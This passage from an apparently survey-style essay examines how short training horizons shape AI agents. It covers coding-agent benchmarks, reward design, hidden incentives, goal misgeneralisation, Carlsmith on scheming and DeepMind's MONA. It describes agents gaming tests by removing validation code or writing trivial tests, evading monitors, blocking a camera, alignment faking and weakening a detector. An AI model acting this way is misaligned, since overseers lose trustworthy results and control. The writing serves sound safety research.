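Instructions to avoid wasteful code lowered erosion from the start but mostly did not stop it from growing. For GPT 5.5, the best model tested, they reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but also reduced the share of checkpoints at which every test passed from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

Those success rates are now out of date. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes pass rates on SlopCodeBench as near saturation for newer models, although it uses a more lenient measure, the share of hidden tests that the final program passes.

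The original benchmark also cannot show that erosion causes failures. Later checkpoints may be harder because they require more, and no agent repeated them starting from better code. Chapados and colleagues came closer to testing this. After each change, they gave agents a list of overly complex functions and of changed lines that the agents' own tests had missed. Compared with a reminder that contained no measurements, the lists reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench to below 0.03 for all four models. The share of hidden tests passed fell by 1.7 points (95 per cent interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1), so making the code much simpler by this measure brought no detectable gain in correctness.

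Chapados and colleagues suggest that simpler code may help only in larger programs that agents extend for longer. Their agents also lowered erosion partly by splitting large functions into smaller ones. In the example above, splitting the function with a complexity of 12 into two would reduce erosion from 0.6 to zero, even if the program's logic stayed the same. Other quality measures can also give conflicting results. *SWE-CI* (2026) found that, on tasks the agents had solved, code from 15 of 20 models scored better than human code on an automated style check, but code from all 20 scored lower on a maintainability index.

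### Building on agent code that passes its tests

A more direct measure of technical debt is whether the next task succeeds. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a method called CodeThread to measure this and applied it to 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. For each task, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite the functions from a description. They kept the rewritten version only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the original task. The same agent then attempted the original task starting from its own version and, separately, from the human version.

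The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from code written by an agent instead of a human. It covers only tasks that all four models could attempt from both versions.

| Source of tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
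| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. The reversals are weak evidence against the pattern. FeatBench contributed only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there is a difference of one task.

Across all the runs, including tasks that only some models could attempt, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases in which only one of the two versions led to success. The human version was the successful one in 64.3 per cent of these cases, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. Over all of the roughly 2,500 comparisons, the success rate was about 5 percentage points lower with the other version.

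When the agent's rewrite changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, when a value is missing, the human function might stop with an error while the agent's function fills in a default and carries on. Both pass the existing tests if no test leaves the value out. The complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would succeed. Changes to input checks and error handling explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had another model examine the cases where only the human version succeeded, and it attributed about a fifth of the failures to differences in the rewritten code and judged about three quarters to be unrelated to them.

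### Building on the agent's own history

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through three successive changes to the same project. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 such sequences from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the human developers' code at that point and once from the code produced by their own earlier changes. Five coding systems, each run with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

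Agents' success rate on these later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both attempts started from the same code, the gap was only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell 14.0 points, from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

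Pan, Zhang and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the code the agent inherited passed all the tests from earlier tasks. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | Change if earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
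| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

With the groups weighted by size, about 92 per cent of the 5.6-point loss comes from code that already failed earlier tests. Agents rarely repaired such failures and sometimes copied them. One agent had to make a program accept text directly instead of from a file. Its code split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. The agent reused this method in the next task and failed again, although it solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

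Once the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. In the last row, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

Much of the overall loss is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the training objective. At the second task, the only earlier tests are those from the first task, so an agent that fails them did not solve the first task. Agents failed the first task more than half the time. A training reward based on those hidden tests would have given these attempts zero, so the loss comes largely from limited skill. Pan, Zhang and colleagues found no measurable loss in the cases where the agent earned full reward, which are the ones that test the objective.

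### Does passing code carry a hidden cost?

CodeThread also used only agent code that passed its tests, but found a loss of about 5 points. This is closer to the result from Pan, Zhang and colleagues than it first appears. In their gain of 2.7 points, an attempt counts as successful only if earlier tests also pass. For the new task alone, they estimate a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. The lower end of that interval is not far from CodeThread's loss. Neither comparison is exact, because CodeThread's second task also requires the project's existing tests to pass.

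The remaining difference may come from how much agent-written code the agents inherited. In CodeThread, an agent rewrote whole functions and then had to change the same functions. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' change for a typical task was only 17 lines, and 55 of the 200 later tasks did not depend on earlier ones. Most of the code around the agent's changes was still written by humans. CodeThread's largest drop was also on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks tend to involve several files. But overlap between tasks doesn't fully explain the difference, because agents in SWE-Maintain were more likely to succeed on their own code and fail on the human code when their earlier changes had reached functions that the next task needed.

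The studies also defined "passing" differently. SWE-Maintain used hidden tests of each earlier request. CodeThread used the project's existing tests to check that a rewritten function matched the original, and those tests could miss differences on unusual inputs. Patel and colleagues also discarded agent code that already solved the second task, which may have removed some of the agents' best work. They acknowledge that this filter could bias the sample.

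The human code in CodeThread may have had an advantage because a model that saw the original project and its fix during training could find the fix easier to apply to the original code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified, one of CodeThread's sources, because of such contamination. SWE-Maintain also uses public projects, but Pan, Zhang and colleagues point out that an advantage from memorisation should have appeared in the group with passing code too. CodeThread also tested older models. Running both methods with the same current agents on private projects would remove the differences in memorisation and model age.

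Even in SWE-Maintain, passing code sometimes caused later failures. One agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which no longer recognises some older names. The developers defined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task used them. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code used the old names elsewhere, and the agent's version then failed 8 of 10 tests on an unrelated task. Such cases were not typical. Among the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, the later task succeeded only from the developers' code in 36 and only from the agent's in 53. The evidence of later harm is therefore stronger for broken tests than for passing code. Passing code may reduce later success by almost nothing after small changes and by several points after larger rewrites.

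### Adding existing tests to the reward

Developers can reduce the first kind of cost by counting existing behaviour in the reward. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, with a reward of this kind:

R = 0 if any existing test fails; otherwise R = the share of new checks passed.

Suppose a task has 12 new checks and 100 existing tests. An agent that passes 3 of the new checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one existing test earns nothing. If the reward were instead the average over all 112 tests, the second agent would earn 0.99 and an agent that passed 10 new checks and broke nothing would earn 0.98, so training would favour the agent that broke a test.

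Partial credit helps because this form of training compares several attempts at the same task and gets no signal if they all score the same. If the reward were all-or-nothing and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, 43 per cent of groups of eight attempts would give no signal. Under the new reward, attempts that break nothing can still receive different scores.

Mehta and colleagues trained on 1,000 tasks with existing tests and 700 command-line tasks without them. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. In one example, the task was to stop web pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing their visible content. The original model reduced the shifting partly by deleting two components. The trained model first listed what it had to preserve, then kept both components.

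Mehta and colleagues report no otherwise identical run without the zero reward for broken tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that penalty. Broken tests were also a minority of the original model's problems. On one benchmark, 84 per cent of its failed attempts broke no existing tests. The examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they illustrate the change but do not measure how common it was.

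Any such reward also depends on the agent leaving the checks alone. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) describes an agent that, after longer training, reached a 65 per cent success rate by removing validation code. The method in *Li²SAO* restores protected test files before it scores a change. The Qwen Team also monitored how agents reached their answers. Together with better screening of tasks, this cut the share of tasks solved by cheating from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent.

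Tests cover what the project does now, so they cannot detect every obstacle to what it will need to do next. The agent's repair of the scheduling program passed all the tests then available. To account for these obstacles, developers could add to the reward an estimate of how easy the code will be to work with, which would act as a terminal value. Robeyns (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained one model with a code-quality reward and another without it. The model trained with the reward wrote code that scored higher on measured quality, and experts who did not know which model had written the code also judged it better. Its code was at least as correct as the other model's.

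However, a quality score is a proxy, and an agent may improve it without making later work easier. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that rewarding a single automated measure encourages agents to game it. Some agents, for example, learned to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality beyond the one they targeted.

### The missing experiment

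SlopCodeBench, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain all test agents after training. They can show what kind of code agents leave behind, but not whether training on one task at a time caused it. A model might write code that is hard to extend because it learned from such code before reinforcement learning began. Human developers also leave technical debt.

The direct test would train two copies of one model on the same first tasks. One copy would earn reward only for the current task, and the other would also earn reward when later tasks that built on its code succeeded. A separate, fixed agent should do those later tasks during training, so that the extra reward reflects the code and not the trained model's growing skill. Both copies would then work through new sequences of changes. If the first copy did as well as the second on single tasks, but later tasks failed more often on its code, the short-horizon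 objective would be the likely cause.

No published study appears to have made this comparison with coding agents. Robeyns compared two rewards but judged the resulting code by quality measures and human raters, without testing later tasks. *WEAVE* (2026) comes closer in another way, by combining related changes from a project's history into one larger task and giving credit for a later part only if the parts it depends on work. This reward produced better agents than an all-or-nothing reward or one that did not account for the links between parts. But all three rewards covered the same combined tasks, so the study did not compare a short window with a long one.

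One likely reason for the gap is the amount of computation required. In *Rufus-Air*, each reward already requires a separate computing environment and a full test run after a long series of actions. Rewarding two later tasks as well would roughly triple the work for each attempt. It would also make the reward noisier, because a later task can fail for reasons unrelated to the code it started from.

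## How short-horizon training can produce behaviour that reaches beyond its horizon

The agents in earlier sections did harm by ignoring what happens after the window. Short-horizon training can also produce an agent that gives up reward now to change something later, even though nothing later counts toward its reward. One possible cause is an outer selection loop, in which developers or a program repeatedly choose among agents by results that reflect a longer period than the window. Another is that the agent learns a goal that extends beyond the episode, and pursuing that goal earns it full reward during the episode.

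### Two tests of short-sightedness

A recommender that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate either by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Short-horizon training normally hides the incentive to change the audience, because the benefit comes after the horizon. Krueger et al. built two small tests to find out which learning methods keep such incentives hidden.

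In the prediction test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero every time gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number every time raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that counts only the current round should still predict zero, because the higher prediction adds about 0.25 to the current error and reduces error only in the next round.

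The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so only the current round's reward counts and the agent should defect. Defection counts as passing even though it earns less in the long run, because cooperation here stands for giving up reward now to change later conditions, such as by making users more predictable.

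### How an outer loop changes the result

Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners now often failed, even though the reward rule was the same and γ was still 0.

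The game shows why. Each agent's policy is a single number p, its probability of cooperating. Within a round the previous move is already fixed, so raising p only lowers the expected reward, and ordinary training pushes p down. But an agent that has used the same p for some time also cooperated with probability p in the previous round. Its average reward is therefore

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2,

which rises with p. Copying the highest scorers pushes p up, even if the score covers only the last step of the interval. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and with short intervals, which give more opportunities to copy it.

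Some learners failed even with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was exploiting a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is enjoying the benefit. They tested this explanation with two other methods:

| Learning method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Passed both tests |
| Population-based training | Often failed both tests in large populations |
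| Outer loop that maximises total reward over T steps | Failed the game, but only when T was above 1 |
| Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop | Failed the game in 10 of 30 runs |

This version of Q-learning averages the immediate reward each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. An agent that mostly cooperates earns about 0 for cooperating. If it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the average for defecting drops and it switches back. In the failed runs that the researchers show, the agent cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and this pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, these failures depended on a contrived start, in which the agent already had one memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

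### Context swapping and the simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy at every step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever agent arrives after it, rather than for itself. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no agent returns to a copy before the next selection, so cooperating gives it no advantage over its rivals.

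In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. None of the Q-learning agents trained with context swapping learned to cooperate most of the time.

The researchers then tried a more realistic case, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made that type of user more interested in its topic and changed how often they came back, depending on how much the article interested them. Twenty recommenders, each with its own simulated audience, learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, population-based training selected among them by accuracy.

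Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically only one type was left after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy alone does not explain the difference. At accuracies above 60 per cent, recommenders trained with selection had changed their audience more than equally accurate ones trained without it. At low accuracies they had changed it less.

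Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to this case because the audiences drift apart, so a recommender that has learned about one audience may predict another badly. In the game, by contrast, every copy of the environment follows the same rules and only the previous move differs.

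The simulation shows that an outer loop can increase changes in users while developers keep measuring accuracy and accuracy keeps improving. It does not show how much real recommenders change their users. The researchers built the changes in, describe the model as extremely crude, and found the pattern only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

### Does choosing models by user retention act as an outer loop?

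Companies arguably create a similar loop when they choose among versions of an assistant by how many users return. Suppose the shop trains ten versions on immediate ratings, gives each to different customers for a month, keeps the one with the best retention and builds the next ten from it. A habit of making customers doubt their own judgement might not change the rating of any single chat, so training would neither encourage nor discourage it. But if the habit brought customers back, it would make a version more likely to be kept.

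The effect could add up even if the link were weak. Suppose the tendency to create dependence has a correlation of 0.3 with retention, and each round keeps the version with the highest retention out of ten. On average, that version would be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on retention, and so about 0.46 above the mean on dependence. After five rounds, with as much new variation in each, the tendency would be about 2.3 standard deviations higher than at the start, even if no version had retention as a goal.

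This argument relies on an analogy with population-based training, and its force depends on how strong the selection is. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of *Scheming AIs*, accepts that researchers add a layer of selection when they keep the models that work best, but he thinks such layers are generally weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating the chance of scheming. A month of retention data is also noisy, and a company makes few such choices. People may return because the advice was good, in which case the loop selects for something useful. But weak selection could matter more here, because scheming requires an elaborate long-term goal, while a habit that creates dependence may need only a small change in tone.

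Context swapping has a rough equivalent in this setting. If the shop assigned a version to each chat instead of each customer, a customer whom one version had made dependent would return to whichever version was assigned next, so no version would gain an advantage by creating dependence. But the shop could then no longer measure each version's retention, so it would in effect have stopped selecting for retention.

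### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also pursue outcomes beyond its training horizon without an outer loop, if it learns a goal that fits the reward in training but extends past that horizon. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

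Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But on every training level, an agent trying to reach the right-hand end would get the same reward as one trying to reach the coin.

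A running agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect better avoidance of lava and monsters. However, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so theirs may also have learned a little about the coin.

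More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. After this training, the agent found coins anywhere in a level.

Rare variation may not be enough. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one training level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.001 of the available reward on average, and training that stops slightly short of the best policy may never correct this. On the levels where the coin is elsewhere, however, the agent could lose all of the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the largest expected shortfall on any kind of level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can still occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not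 when it approximately minimises the largest shortfall. In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the right policy.

CoinRun is only indirect evidence about time horizons, because the agent learned the wrong place to go, not a goal that reached too far into the future. The equivalent of moving the coin would be a test of time horizon in which the agent must choose between coins now and coins after the episode ends.

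### What training can and cannot penalise

Carlsmith argues that training puts no direct pressure on an agent to care about outcomes after the episode, and penalises such concern only if it reduces reward during the episode. For example, the agent that collects gold coins for ten minutes might value each coin collected later at λ times a coin collected within that time. If λ = 0, it doesn't care what happens after the episode.

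If nothing the agent does in the ten minutes affects later coins, training puts no pressure on λ. Suppose instead that the agent can give up one coin in the episode to gain 50 afterwards. If 50λ is more than 1, it accepts and loses a coin of reward, so training pushes λ down. The strength of that push depends on how often the choice comes up. If it comes up in one episode in 10,000, the agent loses an average of 0.0001 coins per episode, which could easily be hidden by random variation.

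Carlsmith gives the example of a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If the model spends that time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it earns no reward, so training discourages this.

A long-term goal could sometimes raise reward during the episode. A goal without a time limit might be simpler and leave more of the network's capacity for the task. An agent with a long-term goal might also behave well in training to keep that goal from being changed. Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent would often create a long-term goal for this second reason, because it improves a network through tiny changes and the first ones might bring no extra reward. For example, making an agent's curiosity last slightly longer would not obviously give it any reason to behave strategically. He does not rule this out, since networks have so many parameters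 that a gradual path may exist where nobody expects one.

### Reasons to expect long-term goals, and reasons for doubt

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting goals that outlast the episode is close to the simplicity argument of Ngo and colleagues. He adds that teaching an agent a time limit may take extra training that developers don't know how to provide. An agent may also measure time in units other than calendar time. If it learns to finish a task within 100 clicks and the user goes away for a week halfway through, the task takes a week longer but uses no extra clicks.

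Developers may also want a model to have some concern for the future. Carlsmith points out that a company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The ratings used to train the chatbot may still cover only one conversation.

Training for long-term results could have a similar effect. A company that wants higher profit next year cannot wait a year to give each reward, so it might reward actions that seem likely to lead to profit. Carlsmith thinks this could produce an agent that pursues later profit, or one that pursues only a good assessment from the company. Even if the agent does pursue later profit, the assessment may not distinguish profitable plans that have harmful side effects from those that don't. He also thinks longer episodes make long-term goals somewhat more likely, because they give an agent practice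 thinking about distant consequences, but he calls part of this intuition hazy.

A goal can be unrelated to later outcomes. For example, a model may have the goal of replying honestly, whatever the reply causes. Developers can look for long-term goals by offering an agent coins later if it gives up coins now, and penalising it for accepting. This works best before the agent understands its training, because an agent that understands it might protect its goal by refusing the offer.

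Sceptics make the stronger claim that nothing in training favours long-term goals. In the forum discussion *How do you even tell that an algorithm is optimizing something?*, one participant says that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. Krueger and colleagues' results for ordinary training support this. But an agent whose goal extends beyond the episode can also earn the maximum reward in each one, so the argument removes one reason to expect such goals but does not rule them out.

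*Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether trained agents pursue reward at all, rather than the tasks they were rewarded for. On a related view, training strengthens a collection of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. A habit such as closing every bracket has no goal horizon. If agents consist mostly of such habits, it may be a mistake to ask how far ahead their goals extend.

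The disagreement therefore depends mostly on which goals networks learn when the reward doesn't determine them. In addition to their argument from simplicity, Ngo and colleagues point out that language models can often do longer versions of a task than those they were trained on. This shows that skills can extend to longer timescales, as an agent with a long-term goal would need, but it doesn't show that goals extend in the same way.

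### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

Myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that reasons myopically. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difference with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward should press it.

Such an agent might still refuse if it reasons that the agent in the previous episode was almost identical and so made the same choice. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if both refuse, it gets 0. It therefore refuses, although it does not care about the next episode. Uncertainty about which step it is at can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. Pressing then has a negative expected value if the chance of being past step 1,000 is more than one in ten.

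Conversely, an agent can refuse the button without looking ahead. It might have the goal of not pressing buttons, which concerns only the present. The Q-learning agents that cooperated in the game stored only two running averages and had no model of the future.

An agent can also think far ahead while wanting only an immediate reward. Carlsmith imagines an AI that helps someone make a billion dollars within a year by legal and ethical means. The AI cares only about the approval each suggestion receives. If its user can recognise good suggestions but not come up with them, the best way to win approval is to plan carefully for the whole year. So a developer who saw such planning could not conclude that the AI had a long-term goal.

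### Evidence from recent models

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, combines both routes. It predicts that a motivation gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training or developers select. Other tendencies, such as a preference for simple goals or fast reasoning, help determine which motivation gains influence when several produce equally successful behaviour. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the distant future may do as well in training as one that wants reward, because earning high reward helps it get deployed and make paperclips later.

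The essay gives reasons both for and against expecting long-term goals when several motivations would do equally well in training. Many different long-term goals would lead to good behaviour in training, which makes it more likely that an agent ends up with one of them. But thinking about the distant future takes time, which favours simpler drives. Developers also test models and retrain or reject those that behave badly. This testing should favour the intended motivations, but it can also favour models that behave well in order to be deployed. A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that the account leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects what it wants, which it considers an important omission.

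The most direct evidence of long-range concern comes from Greenblatt and colleagues (2024). Ngo and colleagues report that, in this work, Claude models explicitly planned beyond the end of an episode to prevent training from changing a goal they had already learned. The behavioral selection essay adds that Claude 3 Opus rarely did this overall, and that it did so for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. This shows that a language model's goals can extend beyond an episode, but not that short-horizon rewards caused them to. Harmlessness is also a value that developers want to extend into the future.

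A model that pursues reward itself may look beyond the current episode if it defines reward broadly. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, an essay from March 2026, suggests that a model might seek reward for every copy of itself, because training texts usually describe an AI as a single character with one name. In one example, researchers deliberately produced a model that hacked its rewards, then asked it to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector. The model considered how to weaken the detector, although nobody would use the detector in that episode. The essay treats this as weak evidence because of how the researchers produced the model.

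The essay also explains why current training may do little to remove a model's concern for other episodes. If several copies worked on the same program and each earned reward for its own part, training would discourage that concern, because a copy that stopped to help another would lose reward. But in current training, episodes seldom affect one another. The essay tentatively estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, a 55 per cent chance that reward-seeking models in the near future will care only about the current episode and a 45 per cent chance that they will look beyond it.

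In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured reward-seeking itself in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that rewarded a certain coding style and users or developers who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed how far the model followed the grader, and it tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on.

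The result suggests that training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward, but it does not show how far ahead the model's goals extend. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect a longer-term aim. Their method could perhaps be adapted to do so by using documents that describe a choice between a higher score now and higher scores in later episodes.

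A model's goals may also change after training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes how an ambitious goal could spread between copies of a model through stored memories or shared text. The goal might only need to arise once, by chance or because someone gave one copy an unusually ambitious task. If a goal spread this way, neither the length of the training window nor a test at the end of training would show how far ahead the deployed model's goals reach.

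## Whether shorter or longer horizons are safer

In most of the examples so far, a short window caused harm because it left something out. Some safety researchers nevertheless want to shorten the window. An agent that earns nothing from later rewards has no incentive to prepare for them, and some kinds of reward hacking need preparation.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), on this idea. MONA targets only what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in an undesired way, such as blocking a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have detected. It does not target single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action, such as flattering a user, earns a high reward.

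### An overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

In a state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest immediate reward plus average discounted reward afterwards:

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …].

An early step that makes a later reward easier to earn therefore gets some of the credit for it. MONA removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

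rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The overseer can be a person, a model that imitates people's judgements, or a research team.

Approval plays the same role as a terminal value, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that exact approval again leads to the best policy. They also prove that if approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can do better than imitating the expert.

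Both results measure value by the reward the developers wrote down. If that reward is a faulty proxy for what they want, MONA would lead to the same hacks as ordinary training when the overseer's approval exactly matched the total future reward. The protection comes from an overseer who judges actions by whether they will lead to what the developers want, rather than by how much reward the agent will get.

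### The theorem on control incentives

A diagram of causes makes the difference between the two methods exact. Each action has an arrow to the state it produces, and each state has arrows to its reward and to the next state. An agent has a control incentive over some quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action. For ordinary training such paths extend to the end of the episode:

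aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

An ordinary agent therefore has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, only two paths lead from an action to a reward the agent is trained to maximise, aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ, so it has a control incentive over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later. The agent may know how to set up a hack, but it gets no reward for doing so.

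Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes the objective, not the trained network. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training, or might accidentally reach a state from which one more step completes a hack.

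### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, learned to solve programming problems by first writing ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem well. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the prompt told it to be a bad programmer, which left room for improvement but may also have affected what it learned.

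Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set receive the same grade, but the agent's program passes 70 per cent of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, choosing the trivial tests earns an extra 0.3 in reward. Under MONA, the reward for choosing the tests is only their grade, so the trivial set earns no more than the varied one.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on measured reward but lower on independent tests, so a developer who compared measured rewards would have chosen the worse programmer. Both methods graded the agent in the same way, and the agent tried hacking strategies under both, but only ordinary training gave the tests the agent had written credit for the program's later reward.

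After 300 to 400 updates, both agents were writing better programs, although the ordinary agent's tests already tended to be narrower. After about 500, the ordinary agent was clearly hacking. Asked for a program that sorts a list, the MONA agent wrote one that did. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. A correct program needed only eight more characters, which would have added 0.016 to the length penalty. Later, the ordinary agent's program just returned a constant.

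In a third experiment, a monitor checked the first of two steps. The agent given ordinary training again learned to evade the check, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

### Blocking a camera

The remaining experiment used a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The researchers wanted only one box in the hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could push a box into the camera's line of sight and then deliver both. Since the second box added 1 and even 50 extra steps would have subtracted only 0.5, the reward favoured blocking the camera.

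Farquhar and colleagues used the value of each state under a policy that delivered one box and stopped as the approval. The agent did not learn to block the camera with a one-step horizon, but it did so more often as they lengthened the horizon. Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking even when the errors were large. Longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera required more boxes, but a developer would rarely know how many steps a hack takes.

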